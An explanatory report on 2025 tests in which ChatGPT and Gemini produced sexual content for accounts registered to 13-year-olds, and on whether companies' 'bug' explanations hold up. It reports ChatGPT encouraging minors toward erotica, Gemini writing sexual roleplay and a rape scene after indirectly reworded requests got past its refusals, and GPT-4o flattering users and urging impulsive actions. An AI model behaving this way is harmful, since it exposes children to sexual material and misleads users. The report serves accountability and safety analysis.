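# When chatbots give minors sexual content: the failures, the "bug" explanation and the safeguards expected

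## How a chatbot decides what a minor may see

A chatbot is a program that answers written or spoken messages in ordinary language. The best-known general ones include ChatGPT, from OpenAI; Gemini, from Google; Meta AI, from the owner of Facebook and Instagram; and Grok, from xAI. People, many of them minors (here, anyone under 18), use them for homework, searching, entertainment and companionship. Since 2025, tests and leaked documents have shown widely used chatbots producing sexual or romantic content for accounts registered to minors and, in one case, sexualised images of minors. The companies variously blamed a bug, an erroneous note, a lapse in safeguards and an unrealistic test.

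Whether any of those explanations holds up depends on how the product works. A chatbot is several pieces of software that run in sequence. Each has its own safeguards, which are the rules, training, filters and account settings meant to keep harmful output from a user. Any of these can fail while the others work.

### Three kinds of content

News reports tend to run together three things that call for different safeguards.

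One kind of sexual content that chatbots give minors is explicit text. A teenager asks for a story or a description, and the chatbot writes it as an author would. Another kind is romantic or sexual roleplay, in which the chatbot plays a character in the scene, such as a boyfriend or girlfriend. This roleplay can go on for hours without an explicit word, so a check for explicit language would not catch it.

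Sexualised depictions of minors are a separate problem, because the harm comes from who is depicted, and the user may well be an adult. In January 2026 Common Sense Media (2026), an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, noted that Grok and xAI were under investigation over the spread of explicit AI-generated images of women and children.

The user's age matters a great deal for explicit text and roleplay, since a company may allow an adult what it refuses a 15-year-old. *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT*, from The Decoder, reports that OpenAI announced it would give adults some content it had previously restricted, and so needed a way to tell adults from minors. A ban on sexualised depictions of minors applies to every user, whatever their age. Failure to recognise a teenager's account can therefore explain why the teenager received erotica,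 but not why any user received a sexualised image of a child. The categories can overlap, since sexual roleplay with a user who has said she is 14 is also a sexual depiction of a minor.

### Who uses chatbots, and from what age

Most American teenagers have used a chatbot, and so have roughly half of the children too young to be allowed to use one. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 children in March 2026, found that 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used one. The share was 58% at ages 9 to 12, 71% at 13 to 15 and 77% at 16 and 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), which draws on a separate Common Sense Media survey of 1,211 young people, reports somewhat lower use among the youngest, with 36% of 9-year-olds and 55% of 11-year-olds, compared with 73% of 13-year-olds.

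Other surveys give different totals. In a survey by the JED Foundation, a mental health group, 90% of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 had used a chatbot, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reported 64% for 13- to 17-year-olds, from a Pew Research Center survey in autumn 2025. The exact number is uncertain because the surveys sampled different groups and asked different questions. ChatGPT has a clear lead, though. In Pew figures that Scientific American published, 59% of teenagers had used it, far more than any rival.

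The risk also depends on how minors use chatbots. In the Pew survey, 16% of teenagers had used one for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice, the conversations most likely to turn romantic. Common Sense Media also asked chatbot users aged 9 to 17 whether a chatbot had ever shown or told them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for someone their age, and 17% said yes. The question wasn't specific to sexual content, so the figure doesn't measure how many had encountered it.

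Much of the use by children under 13 breaks the services' rules. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* set the minimum age at 13, or the age at which users in their country can consent to such services, and require anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission. xAI's *Terms of Service* also set the minimum at 13 and require permission for users aged 13 to 17. Google's *What you need to sign in to Gemini Apps* sets the minimum at 13, or the applicable national age, for personal and school accounts, and at 18 for work accounts. Younger children can use Gemini through parent-supervised accounts, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

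The permission rule does very little in practice. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* found in 2026 that OpenAI's sign-up process does not check for parental permission, and Common Sense Media's *Grok by xAI* found the same for Grok. A parent can link an account to a teenager's ChatGPT account and manage some settings, but the teenager must agree to the link and can undo it at any time. In the Pew survey, 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots, but only about half of parents said their teenager did, so some parents can hardly have given permission for something they did not know about.

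### The model and what surrounds it

A chatbot uses a language model, which is a very large set of numbers fitted to an enormous body of text. A computer uses these numbers to calculate which word or piece of a word is likely to come next, and repeats the calculation to produce a whole reply. The process usually includes some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. The training text includes romance and erotica, and a model that has had only this initial training will continue a love scene as easily as any other text.

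Companies then train the model further towards the behaviour they want. People, or other models following written guidelines, grade sample replies, and the training adjusts the model's numbers to make well-graded replies more likely. This gives the model a tendency, perhaps a very strong one, to refuse to write sexual material for a 13-year-old. No line in the program forbids the material, so when a company calls a failure a bug, there is no such line for an engineer to inspect or repair.

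The system prompt and the filter do what training alone cannot. The system prompt is text the company places before the conversation, normally out of the user's sight. It might set the tone, give the date, or state that the user is under 18 and list what to avoid. The model processes it and the user's words as one long text. The filter is a separate model that only scores messages. OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling*, an older announcement, describes a filter that checks whether text is sexual, hateful or violent, or promotes self-harm.

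Companies also offer several language models at once, some only to paying customers. The default model is the one a user gets without choosing a model or changing any setting. A failure in the default model is more serious than one in an optional mode, because a child can encounter it without looking for it.

### One message, from sign-up to log

Suppose someone registers a ChatGPT account, gives their age as 13, and asks for a romantic scene. ChatGPT is a convenient example because OpenAI has published more than many companies about how it handles teenage users.

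A chatbot first records the user's age, which is accurate only if the user enters it truthfully. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers stated an age for every account they opened, and ChatGPT never asked them for proof. Ortutay (2026), in *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens*, also reported that OpenAI does not verify users' ages. A 13-year-old who claims to be 19 is therefore treated as an adult at first. Some children give no age, because ChatGPT and some features of Gemini's website work without signing in. When Common Sense Media (2026) assessed Grok in January, the website did not check ages, but the mobile app asked users to state theirs.

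Next, another program has to read the user's age from the account record and switch on the right settings. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Teens*, the teenage version turns on automatically if the user has stated an age under 18, a check has verified one or software has estimated one from the user's behaviour. The Youth AI Safety Institute describes this version, which is not a separate model, as "a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers, and interface features". Classifiers are filters of the kind just described.

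The age information that reaches the chatbot may be less detailed than the age on record. ChatGPT's account settings show only whether it treats the user as under 18 or as an adult, and the institute's testers could detect no difference in treatment between accounts aged 13 and 17. The recorded age can also have no effect at all if a new feature never checks it or a change to one program stops the information from reaching another. Telling the chatbot one's age doesn't correct a wrong record either. When the institute's testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds and wrote that they were 13, ChatGPT's replies acknowledged the age, but the accounts stayed on adult settings for the whole week of testing. The language model could respond to the stated age, but the account setting was controlled outside the conversation.

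With the teenage settings on, the model gets extra instructions. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, a table comparing adults' and teenagers' accounts, lists protections against exposure to harmful topics and encouragement to seek support in the real world, on top of the instructions that apply to everyone. OpenAI's longer public document on how its models should behave also has a section on under-18s. In *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*, OpenAI promises to use the under-18 version when it is unsure of someone's age. These instructions can fail if the company leaves them out of a product or words them so vaguely that a love scene seems allowed. The company may also write a rule that allows what it publicly says it forbids, and a model that follows that rule will produce the forbidden content.

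The model then writes its reply. Training and instructions make a refusal likely but do not guarantee it, and in a long conversation where the model has already taken a part, it is more likely to keep playing it. When the institute's testers asked ChatGPT to act out a scene with a gun, it replied that it would not, then began the scene in the next sentence. But it refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay in the same set of tests. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* says the protections are designed to "reduce exposure" to content including sexual, romantic and violent roleplay, wording that leaves room for lapses.

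The filter is meant to catch what the model lets through. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, automated tools check users' messages, the model's replies and uploaded files. When they find a problem, the company typically warns the user or blocks the reply. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) also mentions blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of files already known to be illegal or banned. Hash-matching works well on known images but cannot recognize one that a model has just generated.

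A filter that gives scores also needs a cut-off, which someone has to choose. A hypothetical company might block replies that score above 0.9 out of 1 for sexual content on adults' accounts and above 0.4 on minors' accounts. A reply that scores 0.6 would then reach an adult but not a 13-year-old. If the company applied the adult cut-off to the 13-year-old's account by mistake, the reply would go through even though the filter had scored it as intended. A very low cut-off, however, also blocks questions about puberty, contraception or abuse. The scores can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* warns that language models' judgements are open to biases picked up in training. And a filter that checks messages one by one may miss a harmful roleplay because each line seems harmless by itself.

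The last stage is the log, the company's stored record of the conversation. OpenAI's staff may review content that its tools have flagged, and users can report a chat, but a failure that is neither flagged nor reported may go unread. Children are unlikely to speak up. Of those in the Common Sense Media survey who had seen something unsuitable from a chatbot, only 33% told a trusted adult, and 53% did not. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) states that parents have no access to a teenager's conversations by default. The log also raises a privacy problem, because OpenAI trains its models on teenagers' chats unless the teenager or a parent opts out, and a later request for deletion only stops further use.

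Outside investigators cannot get the log, which is the record that would help them most. A tester who receives a sexual reply on a minor's account has a screenshot of the final text, but it does not show whether the age signal arrived, which instructions the model had, or whether the filter ran and what score it gave. The company can look these up if it kept the records, so investigators depend mainly on the company they are investigating for evidence of what went wrong.

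## ChatGPT and Gemini tested with accounts registered to minors in 2025

In spring 2025, journalists tested ChatGPT and Gemini using test accounts, which adults register with a minor's age. TechCrunch, a technology news site, tested ChatGPT in April, and Lila Shroff tested Gemini for The Atlantic's *Sexting with Gemini* (2025). Both chatbots wrote sexual content for an account with a recorded age of 13, although they are general assistants rather than companion apps, which offer simulated relationships. OpenAI and Google have since replaced the models involved, so these results apply only to the 2025 chatbots.

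### What OpenAI changed in February 2025

OpenAI mostly banned sexually explicit and even suggestive content when it released the first version of the Model Spec, its public rules for its models, in May 2024, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2024). But the document also raised the possibility of allowing such content "in age-appropriate contexts". Joanne Jang, who helped write it, told NPR that OpenAI hoped to start a conversation about whether to always ban erotic text and nude images.

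On 12 February 2025 OpenAI (2025) published a new version. It still told models not to write erotica but made an exception for "scientific, historical, news, creative or other contexts" where such content is appropriate. Both versions used the example of a user who asks for a story about two people having sex on a train. GZERO Media's *The sexy side of AI* reported that the acceptable answer in 2024 was a refusal. The 2025 version allowed the model to either refuse or write the story without explicit detail, but an explicit story was still a violation.

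This probably made the model's task harder, because it had to judge whether each new passage stayed within the limit, rather than just recognise and refuse every request for an erotic story. A user who keeps asking for slightly more can push the story past that limit.

The February version's strictest rule prohibited sexual content involving minors, real or fictional, apart from non-graphic educational discussion and accounts of abuse. None of its rules on sexual content, including the one on erotica, depended on the user's age, even though its examples include a ninth-grader with an algebra problem. OpenAI wrote that many users and developers wanted a "grown-up mode" and that it was exploring how to offer erotica in age-appropriate contexts, but the document did not explain how ChatGPT would tell adults from minors.

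OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), presented the update as a commitment to intellectual freedom and did not mention erotica or minors. It reported that models followed the rules much better than OpenAI's best system from May 2024, but still had considerable room for improvement. The Model Spec itself said that the models in use did not yet fully follow it. Around the same time, OpenAI removed some of the warning messages that ChatGPT showed users, according to Villpress' *OpenAI Addresses Bug Allowing Minors to Generate Explicit Content in ChatGPT*.

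OECD's *OpenAI loosens ChatGPT content rules with adult mode, reduces censorship*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, classed the change as a hazard and listed children among those it might affect. The entry recorded no actual harm. Its AI-written summary wrongly states that OpenAI had introduced an adult mode.

### The ChatGPT test and OpenAI's statement

TechCrunch published its findings on 28 April 2025, days after The Wall Street Journal had reported similar behaviour by Meta's chatbots. Preston and Lawler (2025), in *Openai Archive*, a page of short news items from The Verge, reported that the testers used several accounts with ages from 13 to 17. The testers bluntly asked for sexual talk, and ChatGPT refused only once. The default model at the time was GPT-4o, according to Villpress.

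Mashable's *OpenAI is fixing a bug that may have let kids talk dirty* (2025) reported that in some cases ChatGPT encouraged minors to generate erotica. According to htxt, a South African technology site, ChatGPT offered several kinds of more extreme material to the account of a fictional 13-year-old. A curious teenager could therefore have been led further than they had meant to go. The test used too few accounts to show how often ordinary teenagers had such conversations, but it does show that getting the content took very little effort.

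OpenAI confirmed the failure. In the statement that htxt published, a spokesperson said that protecting younger users was a top priority and that the Model Spec restricted erotica to narrow contexts such as scientific, historical or news reporting. The spokesperson said that "a bug allowed responses outside those guidelines" and that the company was "actively deploying a fix to limit these generations".

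That summary left out the words "creative or other", which made the rules sound stricter than they were. A request for an erotic story is a creative one. OpenAI was right that graphic erotica broke its rules, since the train example treats an explicit story as a violation, but that rule applied to adults as well as minors. OpenAI separately told TechCrunch that its policies do not allow such replies to users under 18, but the statement did not identify any safeguard specific to minors that had failed.

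It also did not say whether adults' accounts had the same problem, which would have narrowed down the cause. If adults received the same explicit replies, the fault was probably in the model or a filter that served everyone. If ChatGPT refused adults but not minors, the fault was in how minors' accounts were handled.

The statement left most of the other practical questions open too.

| Question | What OpenAI's statement disclosed |
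|---|---|
| Did the failure happen? | Yes |
| What caused it? | "A bug", with no faulty component named |
| When did it start? | No date |
| How many minors did it affect? | No number or estimate |
| Was it fixed? | A fix was being deployed, with no completion date |
| Did the fix work? | No test results |

The number of minors the failure could have reached depends heavily on when it began, and that date is missing. If it began with the new Model Spec on 12 February, it lasted about 11 weeks before TechCrunch's report. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two updates to GPT-4o in that period. The 27 March update was meant to make the model better at following instructions and grasping what users implied. The 25 April update made it more proactive in guiding conversations. If that update caused the failure, minors' accounts were exposed for only three days before the report.

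OpenAI withdrew the 25 April update on 29 April, the day after TechCrunch published, saying that the model had become overly agreeable in general. The notes do not connect the withdrawal with minors or sexual content, and they have no entry for the fix to minors' accounts. The timing suggests a link, and an overly agreeable model might well agree to requests it should refuse, but the link is still a guess.

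OpenAI has been more forthcoming about other faults. In June 2025 it withdrew an update to o4-mini, another of its models, after less than a week because, according to its *Model Release Notes*, automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. In February 2026 it reported that it had unintentionally lowered a setting for how long a model reasons before answering, and gave the dates of the mistake and the correction. Similar details about the April failure would have let outsiders judge how long it lasted. The o4-mini case also suggests that OpenAI may have had data on when the explicit replies became more common, though it has not said whether its monitoring detected them.

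There is some evidence that the fix took effect. The Atlantic wrote in July 2025 that TechCrunch had been able to generate the content only temporarily and that OpenAI had released an update. But the article was about another product, mentioned this only briefly and gave no test results. In 2026, OpenAI's *Is ChatGPT safe for all ages?* still warned that ChatGPT may produce output unsuitable for some ages, and urged caution even with children old enough to use it.

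OpenAI took longer to close the gap in its written rules. On 18 December 2025, nearly eight months after the TechCrunch report, it added a section on under-18s to the Model Spec, with an instruction to refuse immersive sexual roleplay with them. By then GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default model, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

OpenAI also returned to the idea of erotica for adults in October 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that verified adults would soon be able to generate it, Fortune (2025) reported. The company later dropped the plan, according to Inquirer's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot*.

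### The Gemini test and Google's reply

Shroff, who was 23, registered a Google account for a fictitious 13-year-old called Jane. Google automatically gave the account a version of Gemini with extra protections for teenagers. Google's policy was also stricter than OpenAI's, because it prohibited Gemini from generating erotic content for users of any age.

Gemini's protections stopped Shroff's first, blunt request for sexual talk. Gemini replied that it was designed to be safe and could not provide something so explicit. But when Shroff asked less directly, Gemini supplied sexual phrases and encouraged Jane to contribute some.

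The next day, another indirect request led to sexual roleplay. Gemini introduced the idea of tying Jane up. Shroff then asked for a rape scene, and Gemini wrote it. Shroff caused some of the escalation, but a chatbot with working protections would have refused much earlier.

The Atlantic published the article in July 2025. A Google spokesperson told Shroff that the examples were "far from typical interactions with Gemini" and had required specific techniques and several attempts. Shroff disputed this, saying that the messages were short and informal, apart from one request that involved an existing text, and that none took technical skill.

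Google may well be right about typical use. Most teenagers who open Gemini are probably not looking for sexual roleplay, and a test like this cannot measure how many of them encounter it. But Shroff was testing whether the protections would hold against someone who kept trying, and they did not. Some teenagers will keep trying, and even a small share could be a large number because schools were already giving minors access to Gemini. Miami's public school system alone had made it available to more than 100,000 high school students, according to The Atlantic, although school accounts may have had different settings from Jane's.

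Google added protections after Shroff contacted the company. A couple of weeks later, Shroff tried again from Jane's account, and Gemini refused both the blunt request and the indirect one that had led to the roleplay. It also refused requests from a new account registered to another 13-year-old, which suggests that Google had not simply restricted Jane's account. But the retest was small, so chance may have played a part in the refusals. A company can also block the specific requests a journalist reports while others still work.

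The public evidence for the Gemini failure comes from a single article, by Shroff in The Atlantic. *Incident 1157* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists no other report of it. The Atlantic disclosed a corporate partnership with OpenAI, a competitor of Google, which is a reason for some care. But the article also described the ChatGPT failure, and in its quoted reply Google did not deny that the conversations took place. Google's decision to add protections also supports Shroff's account.

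### Where the safeguards seem to have failed

The testers happened to open with the same blunt request, so the results can be roughly compared, although they used different numbers of accounts and continued the conversations in different ways. ChatGPT refused the request only once across several accounts, while Gemini refused at first but complied after some rewording. On this evidence, Gemini's protections were stronger than ChatGPT's against a teenager who asks once and gives up, but did little against one willing to ask again.

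The two failures may also have begun at different stages. Gemini's age check almost certainly worked, because Google recognised Jane as a minor and switched on the teenage version. The model also had at least some tendency to decline, since it refused at first. It then failed to refuse once the request became less direct, and any filter that was supposed to check its replies failed to block them, although they were explicit enough for a filter to catch.

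The cause of ChatGPT's failure is harder to identify. The accounts had ages under 18 on record, but it is unclear whether the ages reached the model or changed any setting. The model may have treated the testers as adults and broken the rule against explicit erotica that applied to all users. Or it may have received the ages and written the replies anyway, which would be more serious because the absolute ban on sexual content involving minors would also have applied. In either case, no filter stopped the replies, and OpenAI did not say whether one had run.

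OpenAI blamed a defect in its own product, which implies that ChatGPT would have refused if it had worked as intended. Google emphasised the tester's behaviour, which implies that Gemini's protections were adequate for normal use. OpenAI conceded more, but its explanation is hard to check without knowing what the bug was, or whether "bug" was the right word. Google's explanation can be checked in part against the messages Shroff described, which were not very unusual and could mostly have been written by a teenager.

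## What it means to call such a failure a bug

Programmers call almost anything that goes wrong in software a bug. In the strict sense, a bug is a defect that makes a system behave in ways its makers did not intend, and that someone can find and remove. A company that uses the word in this sense makes a claim outsiders could check, because there should be a faulty part, and repairing it should stop the failure. OpenAI blamed a bug when ChatGPT wrote sexual content for minors' accounts, but it never named the faulty part. It explained two other ChatGPT failures in far more detail, and they show how many kinds of problem the word can cover.

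### The chat titles that leaked in March 2023

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. According to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, a user may also have seen the first message of someone else's new conversation if both were active at about the same time. OpenAI then found that the same fault may have exposed the names, email addresses, last four card digits and other payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window.

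The fault was in redis-py, a free software library that ChatGPT's servers used to fetch user data from a fast temporary store. A server would send a request over a connection, read the answer and release the connection for another request. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before reading the answer, the answer stayed in the connection, and the next request received it. Usually the mismatch caused an error and the user had to try again. But sometimes the leftover data was the right type for the new request, and ChatGPT showed one person's data to another.

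The defect did harm only when servers cancelled requests. At 1 a.m. Pacific time that Monday, OpenAI made a server change that accidentally caused a surge of cancellations.

The leak was a bug in the strict sense, because nobody wanted it and engineers could describe each step that produced it and write a patch. OpenAI tested the patch, searched its logs for messages that had reached the wrong person, and added a check that returned data belonged to the user who requested it.

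Because the library's code is public, outsiders could also test the explanation. A commenter on flyingpenguin's blog post *Privacy Violations Shutdown OpenAI ChatGPT and Beg Investigation* reported that an early repair was incomplete and that the problem still occurred in the latest version of the library. A blog comment is weak evidence about the repair, but nobody could have attempted such a test if OpenAI had only said "a bug".

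The leak was also intermittent, because each connection had only a small chance of returning the wrong data. So a failure can be a bug even if the chatbot refuses a sexual request on one attempt and grants it on the next.

### The flattery of GPT-4o

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 failed in a different way. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

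No part of the software had broken. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score replies on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check.

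That can happen without any error in the code. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.9 for quality and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If quality counts for 80% of the total and approval for 20%, the honest reply scores higher, 0.80 to 0.74. If the weights change to 60% and 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.78 to 0.70. The program adds up the scores correctly both times, but a model trained with the second set of weights learns to flatter.

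This was a training failure, meaning unwanted behaviour that the model learned, with no single faulty line of code or setting behind it.

OpenAI also explained how the update got past its checks. Automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some staff who try out models before release thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific launch test for flattery. It released the update anyway, and later called that the wrong decision. Nobody had intended the flattery, but OpenAI deliberately released the model despite the testers' doubts.

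This explanation was OpenAI's second. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised better training, revised system prompts and more guardrails. The software developer Simon Willison called it "relatively thin". In *2nd May 2025*, Willison (2025) compared the longer version to a good outage postmortem, the report that engineers write after a service fails, but still called the problem a "personality bug". If a careful outside developer uses "bug" that loosely, OpenAI's spokesperson may have done the same about minors' accounts, without intending to mislead.

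### Five kinds of cause

Besides bugs and training failures, three other causes can put sexual content in front of a minor.

In a misconfiguration, a safeguard works but is switched off, wrongly set or not applied to the right accounts. A ChatGPT outage shows how engineers track down a wrong setting, although no safeguard was involved. According to an OpenAI status notice, the company had moved ChatGPT to a new group of Redis servers with the wrong limit on connections. Trial runs missed the mistake because they never reached the limit. OpenAI restored service by switching back to the old servers, and an audit found that the connection limit was the only relevant difference between the two groups. Engineers could likewise compare a minor's account where the filter works with one where it does not.

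A rule error is a written rule that permits what the company says it forbids. Software can follow such a rule correctly and still cause harm. The data journalist Meredith Broussard described a parallel in medicine in her talk *Meredith Broussard, Confronting Race, Gender and Ability Bias in Tech* (Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, 2023). An American formula for kidney function adjusted black patients' scores, so they had to be sicker than others to qualify for the transplant list. Computers applied the formula correctly, and the remedy was to change the formula.

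A policy choice is a deliberate decision that made the output more likely, whether or not anyone wanted the output. One example is OpenAI's shelved plan to offer erotica to adults, which Nolan (2025) covered in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*. If the plan had gone ahead, some minors would probably have passed as adults and received erotica. OpenAI would not have wanted that, but its decision would still have been one of the causes.

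| Cause | Evidence that would identify it | What ends or reduces the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bug | Engineers can point to the faulty code, and the failure stops when they repair it | Repairing the code |
| Misconfiguration | Two accounts or systems differ in one setting, and only one of them fails | Correcting the setting |
| Training failure | The failure becomes more common with a new version of the model, while the other code, the settings and the rules stay the same | Retraining the model or restoring an earlier version |
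| Rule error | The text of the rule allows the output | Rewriting the rule, and retraining any model that learned from it |
| Policy choice | The company made a decision before the failure that it could expect to make the output more likely | Reversing the decision or adding safeguards |

The causes can combine. A company might relax its rules on romantic fiction, train a model that goes further than the new rules allow, and then leave the filter off for some minors' accounts. An explanation that mentions only the filter would be true but would leave out the other two causes.

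### Testing the bug explanation on the ChatGPT case

OpenAI's statement about minors' accounts was only a few sentences long. A reader could nevertheless take it as an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. The company's rules forbade the output.
2. An unintended defect caused it.
3. Engineers can find the defect and remove it.
4. So the failure is no evidence about the company's choices.

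OpenAI never stated the conclusion, but it is what makes the explanation reassuring.

OpenAI's claim that these replies broke its rules is fairly well supported, at least for explicit erotica, which the Model Spec prohibited for all users. But breaking a rule only shows that a reply was wrong, because a company can publicly forbid something and still train a model that does it regularly.

Calling the failure a bug implies that it was unintended and that something was defective. It was very probably unintended. Nothing public suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to write erotica for 13-year-olds, and the company had strong reasons to avoid it. There is much less evidence of a defect. OpenAI had relaxed its rules on creative writing in February 2025, and a developer that makes a model more permissive should expect more sexual output, including some that breaks the new rules. The failure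 may therefore have been a predictable result of that change rather than a malfunction.

An effect of a deliberate change can be unintended without being a defect. A council that raises a speed limit does not intend the extra crashes, but it can expect them, and nobody would blame a fault in the road. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) draw on the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of blame, in which people are to blame for harm they cause through faulty action. They note that fault can mean recklessness or negligence as well as intent. So if OpenAI could have foreseen the replies, its lack of intent would not settle whether it was to blame.

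Looser rules may not have caused the failure. OpenAI's models did not yet fully follow the Model Spec, so the new rules may have had little effect on GPT-4o by April. If minors' accounts could already get the same explicit replies in January, before the change, the looser rules did not cause them.

OpenAI's word "bug" would be exactly right if engineers had built a stricter filter for minors' accounts and a coding error had stopped it from running on them. If the code was sound but someone had left the filter switched off for those accounts, the failure would be a misconfiguration. In practice that is much the same, since engineers could find the mistake and correct it. The public evidence is consistent with a filter failure of this kind, but does not favour that explanation over a model that produced sexual content too readily.

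Engineers can find and delete a faulty line of code, but they can only make a learned tendency rarer. Suppose minors ask a chatbot for explicit content a million times in a month and it complies once in every 50 requests, producing 20,000 explicit replies. If retraining cuts the rate to one in 5,000, a hundredfold improvement, the chatbot still produces 200 a month.

A low failure rate is also hard to confirm from outside. If a chatbot complies with a fraction p of requests, the chance that it refuses n requests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, assuming the attempts are independent. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest plausible failure rate after n straight refusals, roughly 3/n. After 20 refusals in a row, the true rate could still be about 14%. A tester would need about 3,000 refusals in a row to be reasonably sure that the rate was below one in 1,000. A journalist who repeats a few requests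 after a fix therefore learns very little about whether failures have become rare.

OpenAI's spokesperson described the fix as a way to "limit" the replies, which suggests making them less frequent rather than repairing a defect. This is weak evidence, because spokespeople don't always choose their words that carefully.

A company can sometimes undo a training failure before it fully understands the cause. OpenAI largely ended the flattery failure in about a day by restoring the previous model, while it was still working out what had gone wrong. But this works only if an earlier version behaved better. If GPT-4o had been writing erotica for minors' accounts for months, OpenAI may have had no good version to restore.

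The weakest part of the argument is its conclusion, that the failure is no evidence about the company's choices. This would not follow even if all three premises were true, because a company also chooses how to look for defects and what safeguards to put in place against them. The 2023 leak came from a bug in someone else's library, but OpenAI then added a check that stored data matched the user who requested it, and it could have had that check from the beginning.

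Of these decisions, testing matters most for minors. In its review of the flattery, OpenAI described how it checked new models in spring 2025. Staff tried the model, and a small group of users tested it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, and OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health. The description does not mention minors' accounts, but it was only an overview, so OpenAI may have tested them. Still, TechCrunch's testers got explicit replies by making blunt requests on a handful of accounts, and a small routine test would probably have found the same thing. If OpenAI released its updates without such a test, that was a choice, even if nobody discussed it.

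In *Splitting the Cookie*, Broussard makes a similar point about an automatic soap dispenser that responded to a light-skinned man's hand but ignored a dark-skinned man's. Broussard does not believe the makers meant to exclude anyone. The developers probably tried it on their own light skin and assumed it would work for everybody. Even minimal testing by a more varied team would have caught the problem.

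A company can fairly say that it cannot test for everything, as OpenAI did in the flattery review. That defence is reasonable for a change of tone that the company's tests were not designed to measure, but much less convincing for sexual content and minors, because OpenAI's own thinking about erotica already depended on age.

### The case against "glitch"

Scholars of technology have long objected to this kind of explanation, although mostly in connection with discrimination. Broussard, who teaches at New York University, makes the objection in the book *More than a Glitch*, and told Corbyn in *Bias between the zeroes and ones* that a glitch "suggests something temporary that can be easily fixed". For example, mortgage software in the United States was 40 to 80% more likely to turn down applicants of colour than white applicants. The software had learned from decades of discriminatory lending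 and repeated the pattern, so there was no fault to repair. Broussard argued that better data would not help either, because no fair record of past lending exists.

According to netwars' *More Than a Glitch*, a review of Broussard's book, Broussard regards a bug as a substantial fault that deserves attention and is more serious than a glitch. By that standard OpenAI chose the more serious word, so Broussard's criticism does not apply directly to its wording. The criticism does apply to the suggestion of a quick, complete repair.

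The sociologist Ruha Benjamin goes further, saying in a talk published by Data & Society, a research institute, that people learn to think of racism as "a glitch, an accident, an isolated incident" when it is systemic. Benjamin's book *Race After Technology* applies the idea to software. According to a review in E3W, Benjamin treats glitches as clues to how a system works and insists that a lack of intention to harm "is not a viable alibi". Broussard credits Benjamin with the idea that automated systems discriminate by default.

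Neither scholar was writing about chatbots and teenagers, and discrimination is a different problem from erotica for minors. A biased mortgage program repeats an injustice in society, but a chatbot that writes a sex scene for a 13-year-old is not copying a social practice of writing such scenes for children.

Benjamin's point about defaults still applies, though. Companies add refusals after a model's initial training, so when a refusal fails, the chatbot produces what the initial training made likely. The failure requires no unusual event. Gemini's failure in the same spring supports this reading. The simpler explanation is that refusals learned in training were unreliable in both products, although OpenAI and Google could each have had an unrelated bug. This is an argument about what was likely, and a detailed account of a specific defect in ChatGPT would outweigh it.

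In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum argued that bugs are a barrier to accountability because people come to accept them as inevitable in software and hold nobody responsible for them. In a 2022 paper, Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, argue that machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, since some errors do result from its statistical nature.

Companies can also excuse a failure as part of a system's expected error. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program that detects tumours with 94% accuracy. Its developers can treat the remaining 6% as a property of the program, even though people decided that 94% was good enough. If critics won't accept that a mistake was a bug, the company can call it expected error, and if they reject that too, it can go back to calling it a bug. A filter that is expected to miss one in every 100 sexual replies is performing as expected when it misses one,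 but people chose its cut-off and decided to offer the chatbot to 13-year-olds with that filter.

The errors people excuse as bugs can change over time. Cooper and colleagues point out that better debugging tools can make an error that once seemed unavoidable look careless. Machine learning researchers could have dismissed unfair results as bugs, but many developed training methods to reduce them. Sexual replies to minors could also stop being excused as bugs if customers and regulators come to expect a measured failure rate instead of the apology they now accept.

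### What a company gains by blaming a bug

Timothy Coombs's research on how organisations communicate in a crisis gives anyone a reason to be careful with the word "bug". In his theory, the damage to a company's reputation depends largely on how responsible the public thinks the company was. People assign little responsibility for a technical accident and a great deal for human error or deliberate misconduct. A company that calls a failure a bug is asking the public to see it as an accident. If the public agrees, the company can get by with a modest response, because a full apology would cost more and protect its reputation no better.

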